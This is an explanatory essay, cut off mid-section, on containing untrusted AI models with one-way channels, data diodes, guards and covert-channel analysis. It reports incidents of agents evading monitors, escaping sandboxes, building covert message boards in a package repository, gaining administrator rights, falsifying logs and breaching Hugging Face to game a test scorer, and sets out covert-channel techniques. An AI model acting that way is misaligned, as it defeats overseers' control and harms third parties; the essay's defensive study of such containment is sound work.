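# Can one-way information channels limit an untrusted model's ability to scheme?

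## What one-way channels could deny a scheming model

A one-way channel lets information pass in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies have designed computer systems this way for half a century, so that secrets can move up to people with the clearance to read them but not back down to people without it. Some researchers now ask whether similar restrictions could contain an AI model that is useful but not fully trusted. Data could enter the model's network, but very little could leave it, and nothing the model wrote during one run would be available in the next. The strictest version uses a data diode, which is hardware with no physical path for data to return.

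### Scheming, calls and persistent state

An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to be useful but whose aims nobody has verified. It may be well behaved, but its operators treat it as if it might work against them. A call is one run of the model, from receiving its input to returning its output. Persistent state is anything that one call writes and a later or parallel call can read, such as a notes file, a shared cache, or a comment in a code repository.

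Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the operators would reject while appearing to cooperate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, divides it into misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend, and covertness, where the system conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. A model that openly refuses an instruction may be misaligned, but it is not scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, uses a narrower definition that counts only the hidden pursuit of long-term goals such as self-protection or gaining power. The broader definition is safer for network designers to plan around, because a leak does the same damage whether the aim behind it was power or an odd preference left over from training.

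It is still unclear how likely any particular model is to scheme. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) reports that researchers have observed scheming in controlled settings where they gave the model a misaligned goal and information about its situation, but that evidence of scheming without a supplied misaligned goal was still preliminary. The paper calls scheming a "convergent strategy" because avoiding detection helps with almost any goal that overseers would object to. If that is right, operators have reason to prepare for scheming even when they don't know which goal to look for.

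### Why structural limits attract interest now

The usual safeguard is a monitor. This is a second program, often another language model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the extent to which overseers can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The researchers used AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make this possible. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

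A Chinese news summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach), 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

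The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex operations. 凤凰网科技 adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

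A monitor depends on properties of the model that can change with each generation. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report from May 2026, lists several that today's oversight methods rely on, including reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game evaluations. A cable with no return path relies on neither, so it blocks a model however capable it is, provided that no other path exists.

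In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI (2026) concluded that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightening the agents' internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

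Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, doubts that locking systems down is enough. Verma argues that several laboratories locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what the models could do. In Verma's view, laboratories cannot contain what they cannot detect. The objection also applies to one-way channels, because a barrier on one path leaves open any path the designers overlooked.

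### What a scheming model needs from information

A scheming model may need information to move inward to learn about its situation, sideways to contact other calls, and outward to affect the world.

A model that knows enough about its situation to tell a test from real work can behave well in the test and misbehave later. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Operators can make tests harder to tell from real work by removing names, dates and context from the input and never telling the model what happened to its answers. However, these measures restrict only new information. The model still has what it learned in training, and operators still have to give it the task.

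Withholding context can disrupt a schemer's timing, but it doesn't automatically make a model safer, because it might also make it easier for the model to conclude that nothing around it is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

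If a model's calls can communicate, the model can do across several calls what it cannot do in one. One call could store a finding for a later call to read, or two parallel calls could divide a task so that neither half looks suspicious. AISI lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for problems, along with internal activations, written reasoning and external actions. Removing persistent state and any link between parallel calls prevents this communication, but two copies of the same model could still make the same choice without exchanging anything.

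An outward route lets a model act on a hidden aim. In AISI's incident, the route was internet access. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* describes a hypothetical case in which a model covertly passes sensitive US defence data to the press or to AI company staff who lack clearance. Restricting output addresses harm more directly than restricting input or memory. But operators cannot remove all output and still use the model, and even a one-word answer has an effect once somebody acts on it.

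The direction of a restriction therefore determines what it can deny a model. A diode that points into the model's network blocks outgoing data on that line but doesn't limit what the model learns from incoming data. Reversing the diode keeps new information on that line from reaching the model but leaves the model free to send. Clearing memory works mainly against communication between calls, though it also stops the model from piecing together its situation from many runs. Closing the return channel, meaning any path by which information flows back against the intended direction, helps whichever way the line points, because without the acknowledgements and results that travel along such paths, the model can't learn whether something it tried has worked.

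### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied the outward part of this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The customer needs the service to read the data without revealing it to the service's owner.

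The best-known leak in the note is the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy to collect payment, so nobody can forbid the message. But if the service calculates the amount, it could encode facts about the customer in small differences in the total, and the bill would still look ordinary. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. Eliminating the leak takes more far-reaching measures.

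Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and reserved "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for information transfer at all, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies the example to AI agents and also treats information hidden in the billed amount as a covert channel. Both usages are reasonable, because the designers meant the bill to carry a price but not the customer's secrets. For a defender, the practical difference is that the bill still has to be sent, whereas nobody needs the signal in the computer's workload, and the system can suppress it if the operators accept the drawbacks.

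Lampson's note then sets out what confinement would require. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it stores nothing inside itself between calls; otherwise it could collect data and hand it over when its owner next called. The simplest sufficient rule beyond that is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because it would also rule out routine requests to the operating system, which can leak data. A looser rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined.

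For the channels that remain, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller rather than the confined program determines what goes into them. For the bill, the customer works out the amount from a published price list and the service can only accept or reject the job, as with industrial purchase orders. For the computer's workload, masking might mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity so that what an outsider observes no longer depends on the data. Masking removes the channel, but where it would take too many resources, Lampson's fallback is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

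That advice, to remove the channel or else shrink it, still covers most of what a defender can do, although Schroeder de Witt argues that the harm from a small leak is not necessarily small. The advice also depends on finding every channel, and nobody can be sure of having done that. Lampson wrote that a supervisor program has to identify every possible leak and block each one, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

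### Secrecy and integrity

Lampson described two ways a service could harm a customer. It could leak the customer's data, or it could fail to do its job properly. He set the second danger aside, partly because it has no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and partly because the customer can use the wrong output as evidence to demand compensation. Neither reason is very reassuring with an untrusted model, because nobody has verified its aims and a schemer would try to make its bad work look good. Containment therefore has to protect both secrecy, by controlling where the data goes, and integrity, by controlling what the model's output can corrupt.

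Military computing produced a formal model for each. The secrecy model comes from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report written at MITRE, the US research corporation. It gives every file and every running program a level, such as Secret or Unclassified. In the notation of Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, λ(s) is the level of a subject (a running program) and λ(o) the level of an object such as a file, and two rules apply:

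- No reading up: s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The ban on reading up matches ordinary intuition about clearances. The ban on writing down is less intuitive, because an official with a Secret clearance writes unclassified letters every day. Sandhu explains that the rule applies to programs, not people. Organisations trust a cleared person to keep secrets out of the letter, but they cannot trust the person's software, which may contain a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly doing something else. In Sandhu's example, Dick, an honest user, edits a colleague's private file with a text editor that Harry supplied. The editor works well, but it also copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Ross Anderson, in *Multilevel security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces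 the rule to fear of such attacks, which grew after the discovery that a Pentagon command system was vulnerable to them.

The Trojan horse is the closest thing in classical security to a scheming model, and the same defence applies to both. Sandhu reasons that if nobody knows what a program does, the designer must assume that whatever it can read may end up in whatever it can write. Rules based on this assumption hold without anyone having to judge the program's intentions.

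Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) sets out corresponding rules for integrity, which means that a system goes on performing as its creator intended. Sabotage is any improper modification that changes the system's behaviour. An attacker can alter the system directly, or feed it false data or a malicious component. The strict version of Biba's policy reverses both inequalities, so that, with ω as the integrity level, s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o), and may write to o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o). An unreliable program may therefore read more reliable data but not change it, and a reliable program may not read anything less reliable than itself.

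Biba's rules protect everything around a suspect program but don't make the program itself trustworthy. MITRE's report assumes that an outside authority has already checked each system's initial behaviour, and it leaves the problem of malice inside a system to program verification. No such check exists for an untrusted model, so integrity rules can at most stop its errors or sabotage from spreading.

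Under the combined secrecy and integrity rules, a model that reads secret source code has a high secrecy level and, because nobody has verified it, a low integrity level. Sandhu shows that the paired labels form a single ordering in which information may flow only upward, with the high-secrecy, low-integrity class at the top. If the rules were applied strictly, an untrusted model in that class could read everything but could not send information to any other class or change anything there.

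Any useful answer therefore needs an exception. Anderson notes in *Multilevel security* that most real applications need a trusted component that is allowed to break the rules, such as a word processor that helps an analyst cut a Top Secret document down to Secret, and that the Bell-LaPadula model doesn't explain how to protect such a component. Bell-LaPadula also doesn't account for covert channels. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program takes up large amounts of memory, and an Unclassified program can detect this when its own request for memory fails. Sandhu warns that such channels can carry several million bits per second on systems where nobody has tried to limit them.

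### A running example: 10,000 files and 16 verdicts

Suppose an organisation keeps its software on a sealed network with no internet connection and wants an untrusted model to check the code for security flaws. In each run, the model reads 10,000 source files and returns one verdict per file from a fixed list of 16, such as "no flaw found", "probable memory error" and "send to a human reviewer". It writes no explanations and proposes no repairs. The operators intend to keep nothing between runs and to release only the verdicts.

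The verdicts are like Lampson's bill after the customer has restricted its form. The operators want to receive them, but the model chooses which verdict to send. Because the files are secret, a pattern in the verdicts could reveal something about them to an outside reader. The engineers who maintain the code will also act on the verdicts, so a false "no flaw found" on a well-chosen file would leave a security flaw in the product without leaking anything.

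## Finding every path by which information moves

The plan for checking 10,000 source files describes two flows of information, code going in and verdicts coming out, but a working system would have more. The model might need to install software before it could examine the code. The computer would record errors, other jobs might share its processor, and staff would want to know when the run had finished. Limiting the model to 16 possible verdicts closes none of these paths, so the operators need to list every path before they decide which ones to close.

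### Drawing up the inventory

Declared inputs and outputs are the easiest to list because somebody has already written them down. For each one, the operators record who sends it, who receives it and what comes back. A file transfer that appears to run one way may return an acknowledgement, and a system that rejects a badly formed verdict may return an error message explaining why. Requests to tools also count as output, since the wording of a model's search query reaches whoever runs the search tool.

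Shared services are harder to judge. Two otherwise unconnected calls may use the same disk, login system or package repository (a server that stores software for other machines to install). The operators have to ask whether anything one call does there could make the service look different to another call. Caches need particular care. A cache keeps copies of what users have requested so that it can supply them faster next time, so a request to read something also changes what the cache holds. Even if the documentation describes the request as read-only, a later user may be able to tell that somebody made it.

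Logs and error messages belong in the inventory because a model's actions affect their contents, and engineers, monitoring software and sometimes later calls read them. So does resource use, as in Sandhu's example of the program that fills the memory.

Programs can use timing to pass information fast enough to matter. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling a colleague at Honeywell in about 1976 that nobody could send a useful signal this way on Multics, an early operating system with strong security controls. A few days later the colleague, Bob Mullen, showed him two programs. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, at the speed of a teletype, and the only link between them was how long certain memory operations took.

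Some paths run through a third system. Suppose the model's machine has no internet connection but the package repository does, because it has to download new software. If the repository fetches whatever its users ask for, the model may be able to reach the internet through it. The operators therefore have to trace connections from the model's own machine and from every system the model can reach.

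They also have to check the running system, since it may differ from the design. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. An inventory based on the intended set-up would have missed that path.

### Kemmerer's shared-resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a method for finding who could use a system's shared services to communicate with whom, which a list of those services doesn't show. Analysts can apply it to a plain-English description of the system, a formal specification or finished code.

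The analyst starts by listing the shared resources and dividing each one into attributes, because two programs may see different things about the same resource. For example, one may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The attributes become the rows of a table, and the system's operations become the columns. In each cell, the analyst writes R if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it.

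The analyst then adds indirect readings. If one operation reads attribute x, and another changes x in a way that depends on attribute y, the first operation may reveal something about y. The analyst adds an R for y in the first operation's column and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. Kemmerer calls the result the transitive closure of the matrix.

The table below shows this for the code-checking system, assuming it has a package cache, an error log and a status page for staff. The model's context is the text it works from during a call. A small r marks a reading that appears only in the closure.

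| Attribute | Load files | Fetch package | Return verdict | Export verdicts | Show status page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | R | r | r | r | r |
| Model's context | M | R, M | R | r | r |
| Contents of package cache | – | R, M | r | r | r |
| Verdict table | – | – | M | R | – |
| Error log | M | M | – | – | R |
| Finishing time | M | M | M | – | R |

A status page can reveal information about secret source code, though few people would expect it to. The page displays the error log, and loading a file can add an entry that may depend on what the file contains. The closure therefore puts an r where the source files and the status page intersect.

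The analyst then looks for rows that contain both an R and an M. The source files have no M, so they cannot serve as a channel, although they hold the secrets that a channel might carry. For any other row to work as a storage channel, Kemmerer requires that:

- the sender and the receiver both have access to the attribute;
- the sender can make it change;
- the receiver can detect the change;
- the two have some way to start communicating and keep their steps in order.

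A timing channel also needs a clock or some other time reference, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change. Checking the first three conditions for a storage channel is fairly mechanical, but Kemmerer writes that finding a scenario that meets the fourth "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed".

Each possible channel then gets one of four labels. L means the two parties already have a legal channel, N means the receiver would learn nothing useful, S means the sender and receiver are the same, and P means there is a potential covert channel. In the code-checking system, the model's context gets an S as long as every call starts with a fresh context. The package cache gets a P because two calls that are supposed to be separate can both change and inspect it. The error log and the finishing time also get a P if a later call,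 or anyone without clearance for the code, can open the status page.

In Kemmerer's method, the verdict table is labeled L, for a legal channel, and needs no further analysis, because two parties who are allowed to communicate gain nothing from a hidden route. That is too lenient for an untrusted model, because the verdicts, like the bill in Lampson's example, can carry more information than the operators intended. The table can be removed from the list of covert channels, but the information it carries still needs to be limited.

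### How complete a search can be

Kemmerer claimed only that the matrix raises confidence that an analyst has found every channel. In his example, a toy system with eight operations on files, five attributes had both an R and an M, and two of those were potential storage channels. The example also assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, unlike a system that runs thousands of model calls in parallel.

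The result depends heavily on what the analyst works from. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) compares two searches of Xenix, a version of Unix. One applied Kemmerer's matrix to the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code. The search of the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables examined, and a third for another.

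Searching the code takes much more work. One manual analysis of a secure version of Xenix took two programmer-years. Automated tools save labour but can raise false alarms. In SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, a tool flagged 68 suspicious flows, but only 14 caused covert channels.

The same guide describes a stricter test called noninterference. Let w be a sequence of inputs from all users that ends with an input from Y, let Y(w) be the output that Y then receives, and let w/X be the same sequence with every input from X deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

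Y(w) = Y(w/X).

In the running example, X could be an earlier call and Y a later one. If the earlier call ever changes how the system responds to the later one, information has passed between them. Operators can test this by replaying a sample of runs with and without the earlier call. A single difference reveals a path, but finding no difference in a sample doesn't prove that no path exists. A proof has to cover every possible sequence, and the National Computer Security Center warned that doing this by hand might be impractical for a system of significant size.

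### What US standards ask for

The 1993 guide explains the covert-channel requirements in the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems, which sort systems into classes by how much assurance they offer. Class B2 requires developers to search thoroughly for storage channels. Class B3 extends the search to timing channels, and class A1 requires formal methods as well. Developers may choose their own search method, but evaluators will not accept an undocumented one that they cannot repeat on their own test cases. The guide also recommends searching the source code at B2, although the criteria do not require it.

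It would be risky to copy the guide's exclusion of channels that only administrators could use. The guide leaves them out because the organisation has to trust its administrators anyway and they have easier ways to leak secrets. That reasoning works for human staff with clearances, but it fails if an untrusted model can obtain administrator rights, as agents at OpenAI did in June 2026.

The current counterpart is SC-31, a control in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the text, which requires an organisation that adopts the control to identify the parts of a system's communications that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and to estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. Three optional enhancements cover testing whether some of the channels are exploitable, reducing the channels' bandwidth to a chosen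 value, and measuring their bandwidth in the system's real operating environment.

NIST recommends covert channel analysis (control SC-31) for cross-domain systems, and for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. However, SC-31 is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls that organisations start from. An AI laboratory could therefore apply the high baseline in full without looking for covert channels.

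### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI turned a service for supplying software into a message board, reached the internet through it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They installed software from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. OpenAI chose this setup partly for safety, so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public software sites directly.

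The agents all used the same login for the repository, which let them write files as well as download them. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this the next day and began adding their own. This required no security flaw, because the agents were using permissions OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, some agents had also exploited a vulnerability to make the repository contact the internet for them.

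OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the repository as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. By then agents had gained administrator control of the repository, and on 4 July the volume of their activity knocked it offline.

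OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July. It took the shared login away from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

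The next day, agents had a new board. They could no longer leave notes in files, so they put their messages in folder names. They also regained internet access through the rebuilt repository.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

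The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. One agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. An inventory of paths therefore has to include any path that the most persistent agent in a very large number of runs could find, because the other agents may soon be able to use it too.

### Why the agents went looking

Most of the agents on the July board were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On these figures, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

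Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up participating on the board. OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Many had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

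The case shows that agents will find and use a channel nobody planned, but it does not prove long-term scheming. The agents were trying to pass tests, and they discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning. They did try to make illegitimate answers look legitimate, which comes close to the broader definitions of scheming, but OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The difference in motive matters little to someone designing a network, because a model with a hidden long-term aim could have used the same folders.

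Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after using infrastructure in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common during one training run for the main model in the incident. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels when their official collaboration tool was switched off. The overall rate of unauthorised communication in that run stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training in which agents were meant to collaborate. An agent would often leave a note to remind itself of something, and another agent would find it and realise that other agents were present.

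When a model is still in training, the training process can carry information from one run to later ones, a path that is easy to leave out of an inventory. The agents that started the July board came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board was running. Wiping the repository removed the old messages but not what the model had learned about using shared services to communicate.

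### What a matrix would have caught

Much of what happened in July makes sense when the repository is analysed by attribute, as Kemmerer insisted. A repository has several attributes that its users can alter or observe, including file contents, folder names and the record of other users' requests. OpenAI's rebuild dealt with some of these and left others open. An analyst who had written a single row called "package repository" could easily have marked it as fixed on 6 July. If each attribute had its own row, the one for folder names would still have shown both an R and an M.

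METR reports that agents could create the folders using only the permissions needed to install packages. They could also see from the cache what other agents were installing, even before any agent had tried to communicate. Removing the agents' permission to upload files would not have been enough, because ordinary requests left traces that other agents could see. A repository built purely for import would have prevented the incident only if it also hid those traces.

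The route to the internet is harder for this method to find, because a matrix cannot list an operation that depends on an undiscovered vulnerability. The matrix could still have shown that the agents could reach the repository and the repository could reach the internet, and therefore that every sandbox's isolation depended on one piece of software working correctly.

Closing the repository completely would not have ended all communication. METR found agents using other parts of the same service, and some exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository during those days.

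Any such matrix needs a separate row for logs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The examples were small and easy to spot. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An operator who relies on logs to show that a path is closed should therefore keep them where the model cannot change them.

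The evidence for July is stronger than the evidence for the months before it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and received no payment, although it accepted free computing credits. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's review did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's later repairs, so the account of how the first board began and what training reinforced comes from OpenAI's own investigation.

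The incident also differs from others that summer. The agents in the tests covered by AISI's *Incident Report* had open internet access by design, so even a basic inventory would have listed that path. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the summer's incidents together even though they involved different failures.

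OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Two independent layers of network controls now surround these runs, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services they can still reach. It is also building tools that use its own models to search for gaps, which makes sense because agents found the first ones. However, the cached web service is still shared, and in May agents used an earlier version of it to write files to Hugging Face.

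## Choosing a direction and enforcing it

Once operators have listed the paths, they can close the ones they don't need. For each remaining path, they have to decide which way information should move and what will stop it from moving the other way. A firewall rule can block return traffic, but it relies on software that staff may misconfigure or a capable model may break, as agents did with OpenAI's package repository. Governments that connect classified networks to less secret ones use one-way hardware and surround it with software that checks the content.

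### How a data diode works

A typical data diode has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side and an optical fibre between them. Because the receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no sensor, no software fault or stolen password can make data travel backwards along the fibre.

Most network software relies on two-way exchange. To send a file, a computer opens a connection and waits for the other end to confirm that each part has arrived. Those confirmations cannot cross a diode, so engineers put a proxy (a go-between computer) on each side. The first proxy accepts the file over an ordinary connection, closes that connection, and sends the contents across the diode in a form that needs no reply. The second proxy then opens a new connection to the destination. This arrangement, called a protocol break, also improves security because an attack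 that relies on malformed network traffic gets no further than the first proxy.

Either hardware or software can enforce a direction. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal that receives data but has no network connection for sending it. A satellite receiver with no transmitting circuitry or a diode would meet this requirement. An ordinary internet connection with outgoing traffic switched off would also meet it, but only as long as its software worked correctly.

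Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed a patent application on the design, argue that a remote attacker has no network path to such a terminal. They accept that harmful data can still arrive in the permitted direction. A malformed file might exploit a bug in the program that unpacks it, or a fake update might replace the AI model itself. Their terminal therefore checks a digital signature before it processes anything, so its safety depends on whoever holds the signing key.

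### What a guard adds

A diode controls only the direction of data flow. A guard controls content by inspecting data and releasing only what meets a fixed rule. A cross-domain solution combines diodes, guards and other controls into one assured system that manages what passes between networks of different trust or secrecy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019, last updated 2021) cautions that a diode with no other enforcement is not enough for cross-domain security.

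The directorate's basic rule is to block everything by default and let through only data known to be good. This is easiest with fixed-format messages, because a program can compare every field with a list of permitted values. Documents are harder, because a filter may have to take each one apart, discard anything that doesn't belong in that type of file, and build a clean copy with the same content. This can remove malicious code that a virus scanner would not recognise, but confidence in the result falls as the data becomes more complex.

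Some releases also need a person's approval. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, part of the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), requires designated people to authorise all data leaving a classified network and requires agencies to log it. The Australian directorate adds that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. A reviewer might notice a secret project's name in a report but would have little chance of noticing a pattern across 10,000 verdicts.

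Two-way traffic needs two one-way systems. GCSB requires gateways between classified and less classified networks to have separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode and physically separate equipment. Data moving up to the more secret network mainly needs checks for malicious code, while data moving down needs checks for secrets.

In the code-checking example, a proxy inside the model's network would collect the verdict file, and a guard would check its format and size. An authorised person or a pre-approved rule would then release the file, which would cross the outgoing diode to a second proxy on the engineers' network. The source files would come in through separate equipment.

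Several of the directorate's other rules matter more when the sender is an untrusted model. If a component fails, the system should normally block all data until it is secure again. It should not give the sender helpful feedback about a failed transfer, such as the guard's reason for rejecting a file. Filters that handle complex files should start afresh for each session, which also prevents them from carrying state between calls. No single administrator should be able to change the whole chain.

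*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* says that running a cross-domain solution is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of a similar size. It also says that a solution that handles complex data is unlikely to eliminate the risk of hidden messages, though it can reduce how much they carry.

### Three arrangements for a model

**Data goes in and only a guarded answer comes out.** This suits the code-checking system, where the files are secret and a short, structured answer is enough. The guard could require exactly 10,000 entries in the operators' chosen order, each containing one of the 16 permitted codes. It could release the batch at a fixed time, so that the model can't leak information through its working speed. It could also discard any batch that breaks the rules, without telling the model why.

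If the inventory is complete, this arrangement prevents the model from sending out a source file, searching the web or contacting an outside accomplice. It doesn't restrict which verdicts the model chooses or what the engineers do in response. The incoming path also needs protection. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes an attacker on the less trusted network who sends malicious software inward to leak data through the outgoing path. With a language model, the attacker might not need software, because instructions hidden in a source file's comments could influence the verdicts.

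**During the run, the model's machine can send data but not receive it.** The operators load the task beforehand. For example, they might ask the model to write test cases from a public specification. The immediate benefit is that the model cannot use the connection to fetch new information, take instructions from someone outside or adjust an attack after seeing how a target responds. Cutting off results may also affect how the model behaves.

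The model can still send out anything it knows, including a complete attack that needs no reply. This arrangement is therefore a poor choice when the model has secret data, unless a guard checks the output. It is a better choice when the input is already public and the main concern is the model learning from the outside world or interacting with it. The people or programs that receive the output must also have no other way to send results back.

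A model that writes or tests software may need thousands of packages. Operators can copy approved packages through a diode into a store that the model can read but not write to, as Biba's integrity rules require.

An import-only store stops one call from leaving files for another, and it cannot fetch web pages for a model. It does not make the packages safe, so staff still have to check where they came from. If many calls use the same server, its logs or response times might reveal what other calls have requested. Giving each call its own read-only copy removes most of that risk but uses more storage. An import-only store makes sense whenever a model needs tools but has no reason to publish any, and operators can combine it with either of the other arrangements.

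### The acknowledgement problem

With no return traffic, the sender doesn't find out if a file is damaged or the receiving computer has crashed. Acknowledgements from the receiver make the transfer reliable, but they travel in the forbidden direction. Even when every acknowledgement is identical, the receiver can convey information by choosing when to send it.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, examines this problem for a Low system sending messages to a more secret High system. In the code-checking example, Low is the server that holds the files waiting for transfer and High is the model's network.

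One solution is reading down, in which Low leaves messages in its own storage and High collects them. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow this. Low can't detect whether High has read a message, so it can't determine when it is safe to delete one. High can check constantly, which wastes computing time, or at fixed intervals. If High checks once every τ seconds and the storage holds one message, Low can send at most 1/τ messages per second without risking the loss of one. On a real network, High's read request is also a message to Low, so the equipment has to hide the request or make it follow a fixed schedule.

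The other solution is blind writing up, in which Low writes directly into High's storage and gets no reply. This is how a diode normally works. Without a reply, Low cannot detect that a message was lost or corrupted and resend it. Operators can reduce losses by sending every file several times with a checksum, a short value that shows whether the contents have changed. They still cannot be certain that at least one copy arrived.

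An ordinary buffer, which stores messages until High is ready for them, makes the transfer reliable but leaves the timing channel open. While the buffer has space, it can acknowledge Low's messages immediately. Once it is full, Low has to wait until High removes a message. A Trojan horse in the High system could let the buffer fill up and then control how long Low waits for each acknowledgement.

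### How the Pump works

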